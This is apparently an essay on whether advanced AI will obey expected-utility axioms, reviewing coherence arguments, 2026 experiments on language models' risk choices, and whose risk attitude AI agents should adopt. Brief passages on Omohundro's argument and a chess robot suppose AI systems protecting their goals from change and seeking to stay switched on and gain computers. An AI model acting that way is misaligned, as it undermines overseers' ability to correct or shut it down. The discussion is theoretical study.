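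There is a good reply to the claim that unexploited weaknesses are free. Inconsistency can waste resources when there is no adversary at all, as Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* illustrates with a hospital administrator called Robert, who has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. One of his options is a liver transplant that costs $1,000,000 and saves one child. Another is a dialysis machine that costs $100,000 and saves three people. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could save more people for less money by doing the reverse. More generally, unless his choices fit a single price per life, he can move money around and save more people. (The rule is only approximate when some options are too big for what is left in the budget.)

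Robert's case supports consistent trade-offs between things with known results. It is less relevant to independence, because none of his options involves a choice about risk, and a resolute risk-weighted agent can spend a budget without wasting anything by its own standard.

### The price of consistency

Consistency also takes computation, and an agent with limited computing power may do better by choosing inconsistently. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, studies an agent that makes many related choices at once, such as an investor with dozens of assets. He calls a way of choosing tractable if the time it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the menu's description. When the agent's utility function treats all the choices alike, maximising expected utility is tractable only if the function is a sum of separate terms, one for each choice, assuming a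 standard conjecture in computer science is true. An investor who cares about total income would then have to be risk-neutral to maximise expected utility tractably.

An example adapted from Camara's proof shows what can go wrong. An agent has 98 projects and wants the highest expected square root of their total payoff. An official will draw one of 100 tickets. For each project, the agent picks either a private claim, which pays 1 if that project's own ticket comes up, or a common claim, which pays 1 if ticket 99 or 100 comes up.

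| Claims chosen | Total payoff | Expected square root |
|---|---|---|
| Common for all 98 | 98 on two tickets, otherwise 0 | 0.198 |
| Private for all 98 | 1 on 98 tickets, otherwise 0 | 0.98 |
| Common for one, private for 97 | 1 on 99 tickets, otherwise 0 | 0.99 |

An agent that adds up a separate utility for each project always takes the common claim, since that claim pays twice as often. The agent satisfies the axioms but gets about a fifth of what was available.

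An agent following a "greedy" rule goes through the projects in order, taking its earlier decisions into account but assuming that later projects will pay nothing. For the first project, it picks the common claim. For the second, another common claim would add only 0.02 × (√2 − 1) ≈ 0.008 to the expected square root, while a private claim would add 0.01, so it picks the private claim for this and every later project. It ends with 0.99, the best possible result.

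Camara proves that for a large class of objectives, including this one, no tractable way of choosing that satisfies the axioms can guarantee any fixed share of the best payoff as the number of choices grows. The greedy rule guarantees at least half of the best payoff. So pressure to perform well can push an agent with limited computing power away from the axioms.

However, the greedy rule violates continuity, because it gives earlier decisions strict priority over later ones. Under another rule in the paper, the agent calculates both the greedy answer and an answer that satisfies the axioms, then takes whichever scores better on the true objective. This rule never does worse than either, but the utility function that would explain the agent's choices changes from menu to menu. Camara's theorem is therefore evidence against the prediction that capable systems will satisfy all the axioms together,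 but we can infer little from it about independence in particular. The theorem also concerns guarantees on the hardest menus. An agent that has a short menu, or that describes the world coarsely enough, can still maximise expected utility exactly, and on long menus it may come close much of the time.

Omohundro's self-improving system faces a different problem when it tries to make its preferences consistent. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and designs a successor with transitive preferences. The successor has to lack one of these preferences, so it might prefer A to C and pay to exchange C for A. Its designer, which prefers C to A, would regard that as paying to make things worse. Omohundro argues that systems will try to protect their goals from change, and in this case that would give the system a reason to keep its inconsistent preferences.

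The risk-weighted agent is in a similar position. It might design a successor to act for it in the Allais tree. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would carry out the risky plan, while a resolute successor with the designer's attitude to risk would carry out the safe plan. The designer prefers the safe plan, so it will choose the resolute successor if it can foresee the tree. Self-improvement would then remove the sure loss, but the successor would still violate independence.

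### When dealers compete with each other

Omohundro expects competition to hurt inconsistent agents, but it can also protect them, because the dealers who might exploit them have competitors too. The naive chooser paid one dealer $5,000 to move to the safe plan and another $5,000 to move back. If moving the chooser costs a dealer nothing, a rival can offer the same service for $4,000, someone else can undercut that price, and the fee falls towards zero. The chooser still switches to the safe plan and back, but it loses almost nothing by doing so.

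The economists David Laibson and Leeat Yariv show in *Safety in Markets* (2007) that competitive markets protect consumers from many forms of exploitation, even consumers whom a monopolist could exploit. Consumers in their model may have any beliefs about their own future behaviour, even mistaken ones. But their preferences must be separable over time, which roughly means that they value what happens in each period independently of other periods. The result therefore doesn't automatically extend to an agent whose attitude to a gamble depends on outcomes that are no longer possible.

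*Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004), an earlier version of the work, adds that when trading is costly, someone could plausibly make a series of trades that leaves them strictly worse off, but only if they misjudge their own future behaviour. If each of the naive chooser's two moves costs $5 to process, the chooser ends up $10 poorer even though no dealer has made a profit. It could avoid this loss by predicting that it will want to move back.

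A market like this favours agents that can foresee their own choices, but it puts much less selection pressure on the preferences behind those choices. A single platform that handles all of an agent's trades is more like the monopolist, and Omohundro's argument is stronger in that case, especially if thousands of copies of the agent share the same weakness.

### Behaviour that fits any utility function

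Even if exploitability and avoidance were both true, knowing that advanced systems act like expected utility maximisers might not help us, because we can describe any behaviour that way.

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. The program then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for evening visits that the $5 membership already covered.

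Several utility functions make this the best thing to do, even though it looks like a textbook mistake. If the assistant's utility is the number of offers it accepts, accepting all three maximizes it. We can also assign a utility of 1 to exactly this series of replies and 0 to every other, a method that can make any behavior optimal, even aimless twitching. The assistant's probability estimates could also explain its choices, since it might have wanted good value for its user and believed that the discounted membership still included the mornings.

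Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, used this observation to argue that the axioms alone don't imply that advanced AI will pursue goals in any worrying sense. Redescribing outcomes caused a similar problem for the Allais choices, which Broome addressed by asking which differences between outcomes it is rational to care about. A forecaster has to ask which differences an actual system is likely to care about, and this can't be worked out from the axioms.

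The prediction therefore depends heavily on assumptions about the utility function. A robot whose utility rises by 1 for every chess game won, at any time and in any place, has a reason to stay switched on and acquire more computers. A robot whose utility depends only on making a good move in the present game may have no such reason, though it can satisfy the axioms just as well. We would learn more about the danger from evidence about which goals training produces than from evidence that the system satisfies the axioms.

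Grace accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but denies that this makes the arguments empty. She cares whether they change the probability of various behaviours, which they can do without ruling any out. She also distinguishes between looking consistent and being consistent. Suppose two parked cars look the same from outside, but the couple in one is happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The second couple has a reason to settle its dispute and will probably drive off. Likewise, if the assistant really wants to save its user money, the wasted dollar gives it or its developers a reason to change how it chooses.

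Grace expects such repairs to be small. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls, depending on the occasion, will probably settle on something like 12 rather than come to want one elaborate sequence of trades. It will then pursue roughly the same goals as before, with less waste. This answers Shah's point as an objection to the forecast, provided that the system has something like preferences that can conflict. Grace concedes that if the system has only a tendency to behave in certain ways, the arguments may not apply to it directly, although its makers may still want to correct it.

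### How far the pressure reaches

Grace also says that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. After hundreds of thousands of years, people still make the Allais choices. But she adds that computers have quickly done things that took biological and cultural evolution far longer, so the human record is a poor guide to how fast AI will change. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly concludes that the arguments don't imply that advanced systems must obey the axioms, but do suggest some pressure towards them.

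Greater intelligence may even make an agent less likely to obey the axioms. Many animals seem to come closer than people to satisfying them. A mind that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent, and may find it harder to notice when two of them conflict. This is only suggestive, since a more capable mind can also put more effort into checking for conflicts.

A weaker prediction survives, which is that training and competition push systems towards the axioms mainly in situations they often meet, and most of all where inconsistency would leave them worse off. An AI system that deals with people would then be hard to exploit with any trick a person could think of, but it might remain inconsistent about choices that it seldom faces or that nobody can profit from. Yudkowsky's original claim was close to this. The Arbital entry allows for inconsistencies that do no damage,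 and for systems that become powerful because someone runs a fixed algorithm on a lot of hardware and prevents it from improving itself. It also warns that a plan for safe AI shouldn't depend on the system turning out to be consistent.

Even the weaker prediction needs a qualification for independence. Training and competition penalise losses, and the risk-weighted agent can stop losing money to the dealer either by becoming an expected utility maximiser or by sticking to its policy. If its developers score it on complete episodes with familiar offers, training it to avoid the dealer's trades won't favour the first change over the second. Any further pressure towards expected utility has to come from the score itself, for instance because the developers select for a high average.

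When a resolute agent trades with strangers, receives offers it didn't foresee and keeps no record between sessions, it can lose money where an expected utility maximiser would not. If exploitation ever drives AI systems to satisfy independence, it will probably do so first in agents that trade under these conditions.

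## How language models choose between gambles

Companies already use language models to give financial advice and to make some choices for people. In 2026 several research groups tested whether the models' choices between gambles follow the axioms. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually draws each token at random from probabilities it has calculated. It can therefore give different answers to the same question. A test of the independence axiom has to separate the model's preferences from this randomness.

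### Pairs of gambles with a common part

One test uses Kahneman and Tversky's variant of the Allais choices. In their experiment, 80% of people took a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000. But when both probabilities were divided by four, which adds the same 75% chance of nothing to each option, 65% took the 20% chance of $4,000 over the 25% chance of $3,000. Economists call this violation of independence the common ratio effect.

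Many experimenters look for the effect by checking whether people choose the $3,000 option equally often in both pairs. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, explain how this test can mislead, crediting Loomes (2005) and McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) with identifying the problem. Suppose an agent calculates each option's expected utility correctly, but a separate random error then changes each result. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, while the errors stay the same size. The errors therefore decide more of the choices in the scaled-down pair and push the shares towards one half, so the agent seems to violate independence even though its underlying preferences satisfy it.

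Language models that answer with a single token have this kind of noise. The model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that the usual way of drawing a token is equivalent to adding an independent random error to each score and picking the token with the highest total. So if a model's scores are proportional to expected utility, the usual test is biased against it.

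Suppose the sure $3,000 scores 2 points more than the 80% chance of $4,000. In the scaled-down pair, the difference is then 0.5 points.

| Temperature | Chooses $3,000 in the original pair | Chooses the chance of $3,000 in the scaled-down pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.97% | 88% |
| 1 | 88% | 62% |
| 4 | 62% | 53% |

The model's scores are the same in every row, so the apparent violation depends on the temperature, which the experimenter sets. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the higher-scoring answer, and the violation disappears.

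Noise does not have this effect if it comes from a utility function that varies from one occasion to the next, because the agent then satisfies independence on every occasion and the usual test is fair. Because nobody knows in advance which kind of noise an agent has, Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend checking which option the agent chooses more than half the time. In the table, that is always the $3,000 option, so there is no violation. Kahneman and Tversky's subjects still fail this majority test, because most of them switched. In one collection of 143 experiments on people, 79% show the common ratio effect by the usual test. By the majority test, 41% show it and 7% show the reverse effect.

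McGranaghan and colleagues proposed instead asking people what sum would be exactly as good as each gamble, and found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that random errors can also distort these valuations, and that even an expected utility maximiser's average valuations can differ by almost any amount.

Whether a test detects a violation of independence also depends on which gambles it uses. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated an agent that follows prospect theory, which violates independence, on 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Its preference reversed in only 383 of them, all with a sure prize between 0.8 and 1.2 times the gamble's average payoff. An experimenter who picks a few gambles without first finding where the agent is close to indifferent may therefore miss a real violation.

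Language models also tend to favour options in a particular position. A model that always picks the first option would pass any test of independence that lists the safer gamble first in both pairs, so a fair test presents each pair in both orders.

### A questionnaire for the four axioms

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of openly available models on all four axioms. To test completeness, they asked each question twice with the options in a different order, and counted a changed answer or a refusal to rank as a violation. For transitivity, they had the model compare three options in pairs. For continuity, they offered a choice between $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in five-point steps, and checked whether the model switched only once. For independence, they checked whether the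 model's choice between two lotteries stayed the same when they mixed each with a third.

Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered directly. Tak and colleagues think models that answer directly violate the axioms so often that it makes little sense to use them in economic settings.

However, a good score on independence is only weak evidence that a model follows expected utility theory. In the published example, one option has a 67% chance of $30 and the other a 67% chance of $20, and both otherwise pay $10. The first option is never worse and usually better, so agents who follow the rival theories would choose it too. The risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² and utility linear in money values the two options at about $18.98 and $14.49, and people who make the Allais choices would also take the first. The question can therefore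 detect a confused model, but it can't distinguish expected utility theory from its main rivals. The prompt also tells the model to maximise its monetary gain, so a correct answer may show only that the model follows instructions.

Tak and colleagues removed randomness from the model's answers by having it always pick the highest-scoring token. When the answer is a single token, this gives the option the model would choose most often if it sampled at random. When the model reasons first, this gives the conclusion of a single line of reasoning, and most randomly sampled lines might reach a different one.

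### Risk-neutral answers

Tak and colleagues studied one model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. They gave it choices between a sure sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble for a single prize, whose average payoff was within 15% of the sure sum. When it reasoned before choosing, the model switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble once the gamble's average payoff matched the sure sum. The fitted curves for its utility and its weighting of probabilities were both close to straight lines, as they would be for an agent that maximises its average payoff.

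A risk-neutral agent satisfies independence, but we can't tell from these questions whether Qwen3-4B is risk-neutral. A risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p², whose utility is the square of the money it receives, would make the same choices as a risk-neutral one. It values a chance p of G dollars at p²G², the square of the gamble's average payoff, and a sure S dollars at S². It therefore takes the gamble exactly when the average payoff is higher than S.

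Now offer this agent the Allais choices with $1.5 million in place of $5 million. In units of a million dollars, the sure million is worth 1 and the mixed gamble is worth

0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (1.5² − 1) = 0.9926,

so the agent takes the sure million. In the other pair, the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.0121 and the 10% chance of $1.5 million is worth 0.0225, so it takes the smaller chance of more money. These choices violate independence, though no choice between a sure sum and a single prize would have revealed the violation.

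The model was much less neutral when the probabilities weren't given. Tak and colleagues offered it a prize for drawing a red ball, either from an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls or from one with unknown proportions. The model nearly always chose the known urn. In people, preferring known chances can violate the version of independence that covers events without given probabilities. But this choice alone can't establish a violation, because the model might have treated red as less than 50% likely in the unknown urn. One would also have to offer the same prize for black and see whether the model still avoided the unknown urn.

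Older models seemed to be developing in the opposite direction. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024 with questions that psychologists had used to find biases in people. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six questions about preferences, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. Larger and newer models moved further from expected utility theory, although they answered questions about probability more accurately. Telling the models to act as rational investors who use expected utility helped only modestly.

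One of the questions shows that people can violate expected utility theory without violating independence. A person who has just received $1,000 chooses between another $500 and an even chance of another $1,000. A person who has just received $2,000 chooses between losing $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. In terms of final sums, both are choosing between a sure $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first case and the gamble in the second. They treat the same final sums differently because of the wording, whereas the Allais choices can violate independence even if the wording has no effect.

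### Choosing a portfolio with one token

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models in June 2026. They asked each model to choose between two investment portfolios, described by average annual return and standard deviation, and made it answer with only A or B, without reasoning first. They read the scores of seven openly available models directly, and estimated the preferences of five commercial models mainly from repeated answers.

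To measure risk aversion, they assumed that a portfolio's value is

average return − β × average squared return,

with returns in per cent. A model with β = 0 considers only the average return, and a higher β means more caution.

| Model | β | Consistent rankings of three portfolios | Equal treatment of identical portfolios | Stable odds with a third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.003 | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
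| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.003 | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.004 | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.005 | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
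| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.008 | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.009 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.011 | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |

A score of 1 in the last three columns is perfect. Every model was risk-averse, but the degree varied enough to change how the fitted formula ranks some portfolios. For the six models at the top of the table, the formula ranks a portfolio that returns 13% on average with a standard deviation of 30% above one that returns 9% with a standard deviation of 10%. For the other six, it ranks the safer portfolio higher.

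Buchanan and Foster also ran three tests that are not in the table. All twelve models preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, and the models satisfied continuity wherever the researchers could test it. Most models also assigned nearly all their probability to the permitted letters, though the larger Llama model assigned about a quarter to other tokens.

When both letters stood for the same portfolio, many of the models chose one letter almost every time. To remove this bias, Buchanan and Foster asked each question in both orders. For example, suppose the letter A adds 3 points to an option's score and one portfolio is worth 1 point more than the other. A leads by 4 points when it stands for the better portfolio and by 2 when it stands for the worse. Half the difference between those leads is 1 point, which is how much more the better portfolio is worth. Buchanan and Foster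 argue that the bias has no economic consequence, because it decides the answer only when the portfolios are the same. But in this example, a user who asks once at a temperature of 1 and labels the worse portfolio A has an 88% chance of getting that portfolio. The models' nearly perfect results for consistent rankings are based on the corrected scores, so a model's individual answers may be less consistent.

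Risk aversion isn't evidence against independence here either. The formula is the expected value of the utility function x − βx², where x is the return, so it satisfies the axiom whatever β is. Buchanan and Foster assumed this form and then estimated β. To test the axiom, they would have needed to mix each of two portfolios with the same third one and check whether the model's preference between them stayed the same.

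### Two conditions called independence

The last column of the table reports a test of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio, C, that was worse than both A and B, and checked whether the odds of choosing A over B stayed the same. C is a separate option that the model can reject, unlike the common part in a test of the independence axiom.

An agent can pass either test and fail the other. The risk-weighted agent from the Allais example violates the independence axiom, but it gives every lottery a fixed value, so adding a third option doesn't change how it ranks the first two. Now suppose a model ranks lotteries by expected utility, but adding a third lottery, C, halves all the differences between its scores. Its preferences satisfy the axiom, but its odds of choosing A over B change when C is added.

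This version of the condition is also stricter than the usual one because it covers the strength of a preference as well as its direction. Suppose A leads B by 2 points in a menu of two and by 1 point after C is added. At a temperature of 1, the model picks A over B 88% of the time before C is added and 73% after. It still prefers A, but it scores only 0.54 on this test. Gemma 4's average of 0.122 corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds, and the smaller Llama model's 0.920 to a change of about 17%.

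Buchanan and Foster find that the order of the models' preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, so the weak results matter mainly when two options are close. In those cases, a seller who writes the menu might be able to influence the choice by adding a bad third offer. This risk is a good reason to test an AI agent before letting it shop for people, but it does not show whether the agent obeys the independence axiom.

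### Why one study finds caution and the other doesn't

Qwen3-4B was almost risk-neutral in Tak and colleagues' experiment, while all twelve of Buchanan and Foster's models were risk-averse. One difference is that Qwen3-4B reasoned before choosing. A model that writes out its reasoning can calculate and compare the options' average payoffs. Tak and colleagues found that the choices of models that didn't reason first often depended little on which option had the higher average.

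But mistakes in arithmetic can't explain the caution in Buchanan and Foster's experiment, because their prompt already states the average return. To maximize it, a model would only have to compare two numbers. The prompt also gives the standard deviation and calls the question a choice of "annual financial portfolio". People who write about investing often treat a high standard deviation as a drawback, so the wording may itself encourage caution. A question about winning $50 looks more like a textbook exercise in which the higher average is the right answer.

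The size of the stakes could also reconcile the results, because a single utility function can produce both. An investor with logarithmic utility and all their wealth in the portfolio has a β of about 0.005, near the middle of the models' range. If that investor has $100,000, they value an even chance of $200 at about $99.95 and so look risk-neutral when choosing between the gamble and a sure $100. Researchers would have to vary reasoning, wording and stakes separately in the same model to find out which explains the difference.

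### Bids for an endless game

In the St Petersburg game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, and it doubles with each further toss. Each possible toss adds $1 to the average payoff, so the average is infinite. Yet people offer only small sums to play. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of them gave a finite amount, and the median was $10.

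The models' bids no longer look like human caution once the game has a limit. When Huang and colleagues capped the game at 20 tosses, the average payoff became $21, and 26 of the 28 models bid in line with that average. In another version, where the models could play 100 times and bid at most $100 a game, about half bid the full $100.

Given these numbers, at least eleven models must have bid more for the shortened game than for the original, although the shortened game never pays more and sometimes pays less. An expected utility maximiser that prefers more money to less can't do this, however cautious it is, and neither can the risk-weighted agent. The models may be calculating the average payoff when it is finite and otherwise giving a number that sounds reasonable. If so, a utility function fitted to one set of bids would predict the other badly.

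Huang and colleagues also asked the models to answer as a human would, and compared models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. Both the prompt and the training often lowered the bids, but the pattern across versions of the game mostly stayed the same.

### Training a model towards a chosen risk attitude

Developers can change a model's answers more directly. Buchanan and Foster trained the smaller Llama model towards two target values of β, 0.0001 and 0.0045. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated how likely an agent with the target β would be to choose each one, then adjusted the model to bring its own probabilities closer to those. On pairs it had not seen in training, the model's estimated β was 0.000087 for the lower target and 0.00456 for the higher one.

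The paper reports that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but both are more than three of its reported standard errors from the estimates. The differences are tiny in practice. Training also largely removed the bias towards one letter, raising the score for identical portfolios from 0.836 to about 0.99. The score for stable odds with a third option rose from 0.920 to 0.948 for the nearly risk-neutral version and fell to 0.800 for the more cautious one.

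The new pairs had the same format as the training pairs, so this success may not carry over to other kinds of choice. The models that Dhoot and colleagues trained on worked answers often failed when the format changed.

### From stated gambles to long tasks

In most of these experiments, the model answers a question about money it will never receive. Tak and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3-8B had to choose between $20 and $30. Its written reasoning went back and forth between the $30 and "indifferent", on the grounds that an AI has no personal preferences and can't receive money. A model that reasons this way about hypothetical money may choose differently when it has a real budget to spend.

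Long tasks also rarely come with stated probabilities, so an agent that books the more expensive flight may be cautious, or it may overestimate the risk of missing a connection. Buchanan and Foster limit their claims to the preference a model shows before it reasons, and leave open whether that preference lasts through longer deliberation.

An agent's attitude to risk may also change during a task. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act as though it were afraid, it almost never gambled. When they told it to act angry, it sometimes gambled even when the sure sum was higher than the gamble's average payout. Alarming text in an email or on a web page might have a similar effect. If an agent's preferences changed in this way between two related choices, it might seem to violate independence when it had only changed its preferences.

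A single question also can't show whether an agent is naive, sophisticated or resolute. To find out, an experimenter could give it the Allais tree in stages. The agent would choose a plan, learn that the ticket is among the first eleven, and then choose again. The experimenter would delete the earlier plan from the conversation in only some of the runs. If the agent takes the gamble after planning to keep the million, it is dynamically inconsistent. If it does so only when the plan is missing, better memory might prevent the loss without changing the agent's attitude to risk.

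## Whose attitude to risk an AI agent should act on

Developers who can train a model towards a chosen attitude to risk still have to choose one. A self-driving car could be as cautious as its owner, or every car in the fleet could follow one rule set by the manufacturer. An artificial agent that can't bear moral responsibility acts on some human's behalf, and it is often unclear whose. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. The car might act for a "low-level" agent, such as its owner, who would otherwise have made the decision, or for a "high-level" agent, such as a designer or regulator, who settles thousands of such decisions at once.

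Most designers set an agent's attitude to risk without discussing it. They write an objective function, which scores each outcome by how well it meets the agent's goals, and then program or train the agent to maximise the expected score. Thoma points out that this requires more than the axioms do. Because the score measures how well the goals are met, an agent that maximises the expected score must be risk neutral about the goals themselves and can't show pure risk aversion. A designer could make the agent more cautious without violating independence by making the score rise less with each further gain, but the score would then no longer measure what the outcomes are worth.

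### One rescue and a hundred rescues

In Thoma's first case, a rescue centre has one team and can send it to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. If every life counts the same, the second accident has the higher average, 1.5 lives saved, so a risk-neutral centre has to send the team there. Thoma thinks many people would save the one person for certain, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. She then lowers the chance of saving the three to 34%. The average is now 1.02, so a risk-neutral centre still has to take the gamble.

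In Thoma's second case, a self-driving car approaches someone who is stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing, so a risk-neutral car changes lanes. Thoma expects that many people would stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. That choice requires an unusually strong aversion to small risks of the worst result. The risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² saves the one person for certain in the first case, but it changes lanes in the second, because it roughly doubles the weight of both dangers and so ranks them in the same order as the risk-neutral car.

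Thoma argues that if an artificial agent acts for the person who would otherwise have decided, it should be able to share that person's caution. Designers could give the agent adjustable risk settings, or build in the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk when they don't know the user's attitude.

The same choices look different to someone who has to choose one rule for a hundred rescues. The safe rule saves 100 people. The risky rule saves 150 on average, and if the rescues are independent, Thoma puts the chance that it saves fewer than 100 at under 0.5%. The actual chance is about 1 in 2,300, because the rescues have the same numbers as Samuelson's bet, with lives in place of hundreds of dollars. Over 100,000 independent lane choices, staying in lane leads to 300 expected deaths, while changing lanes leads to 200 and has about a 0.7% chance of causing more than 250. Thoma concludes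 that a designer would be unreasonable to choose the safe rule in either case. Agents that act for designers or regulators should therefore be risk neutral in each decision.

The number of decisions needed for the averages to be reliable depends on how much better the gamble is on average. In the version with a 34% chance of saving three people, the risky rule still has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the safe one over a hundred rescues. It would take about 33,000 rescues to bring that chance below 0.5%. A company that sells a few dozen systems may never face that many decisions.

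Both positions have drawbacks. If each car copies its owner's caution, the fleet will almost certainly kill more people. If the manufacturer imposes risk neutrality, companies and governments gain control over choices that individuals used to make, and owners must live with the results of risks they would not have taken. It is also harder to say that owners and designers share responsibility, since each can object that the rule makes sense only from the other's position.

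### When copies fail together

Thoma stipulates that the rescues are independent. Rescues directed by copies of one model may not be, because the copies share the same training and can make the same mistake on the same day. Suppose a hundred centres use one model, which may have a hidden flaw in how it judges road conditions. The table gives invented figures for a model that always takes the gamble. In every row, each gamble on its own has an even chance of saving three people.

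| How the results are linked | Average number saved | Chance of saving fewer than 100 | Value to a risk-weighted designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 150 | 0.04% | 142 |
| 10% chance of a flaw that cuts success to 5% | 150 | 10% | 130 |
| 40% chance of a flaw that makes every gamble fail | 150 | 40% | 88 |
| All succeed or all fail | 150 | 50% | 75 |

If there is no flaw, each gamble in the second row succeeds 55% of the time, and each gamble in the third row succeeds five times in six. The last column uses r(p) = p² and counts every life equally, so the safe rule is worth 100.

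In the second row, adding more centres doesn't help. Even with ten thousand, the risky rule still has a 10% chance of doing worse than the safe rule. If the flaw is there, the risky rule saves about 15 people for every 100 the safe rule would have saved.

A risk-neutral designer takes the gamble in every row, since the average never changes. But Thoma's argument is meant to persuade designers who are not risk neutral, by showing them that the gamble is virtually certain to turn out better, and this is no longer true once the failures are linked. The risk-weighted designer still gambles in the second row but prefers the safe rule in the last two. So the high-level position supports risk neutrality only to the extent that the decisions are independent, which a developer would have to check. Running different models in different centres would restore some of the independence.

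Another argument for the gamble doesn't depend on independence. Four people are in danger at the two accidents. Someone who knew they would be one of the four, but not which, would have a 25% chance of being rescued under the safe rule and a 37.5% chance under the risky one. They will either be rescued or die, so caution gives them no reason to prefer the lower chance. The same reasoning favours changing lanes, which lowers the chance of death from 0.1% to about 0.067% for someone equally likely to be the pedestrian or either passenger.

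This argument is based on the interests of the people at risk, which are left out if the only choice is between the owner's attitude to risk and the manufacturer's. It is strongest when the danger could affect anyone. It is much weaker when an agent invests one person's savings, because that person bears the losses and may prefer a smaller but safer return.

### Matching a user's attitude

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, consider agents of this second kind. They imagine two people, Nate and Kate, who agree on how much better one restaurant is than another and on the chance of getting a table there. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the worse restaurant. An AI assistant that knew only their tastes and the probabilities could not choose for each of them as they would choose for themselves.

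Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to build an AI assistant. A proxy represents its user by copying the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool has an attitude that its developer chose because it gets good results, and users pick from a menu, as they do with pension funds. Which is better depends partly on why people are cautious. If an adviser takes a wild risk with your savings and wins, you have lost nothing if your caution was only a strategy for getting what you want, but if you also mind having such risks taken on your behalf, the adviser has done something you didn't want, even though you are richer.

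A developer can compromise between full deference to the user and a single fixed attitude, for instance by letting the agent match its user within limits, or by starting it at risk neutrality and letting it move only part of the way toward the user's attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues think limits may be needed because developers owe users a duty of care. A developer who releases an agent without testing how it handles risk is negligent, and one who knows that the risks are unreasonable and releases it anyway is reckless. They ask whether it would be responsible to offer a financial assistant that puts everything into lottery tickets, even to a customer who wants one. They give no general threshold for recklessness because it depends on the stakes and the setting.

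When the developer doesn't know the user's attitude to risk, Buchak has proposed assuming the most cautious attitude within reason. In her example, a driver who finds broken seatbelts needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to repair the belts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this counts the harm of losing something but not the harm of missing a gain. Missed gains can be large. They reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab in which $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grows to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one. The aggressive portfolio's worst loss was 44%, compared with 14% for the conservative one. A client who would have accepted the larger loss has a reason to complain about an agent that assumed otherwise.

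To copy a user's attitude to risk, the agent has to learn it. It could imitate the user's past decisions, follow the user's own description, or fit a model to the user's choices between options. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that hypothetical choices predict real ones poorly and that different ways of asking give inconsistent results. They also suggest that after a bad result the agent could tell the user how likely it had been and ask whether to keep taking such risks. The answers would be informative, but an agent that asks only after losses may learn to be too cautious.

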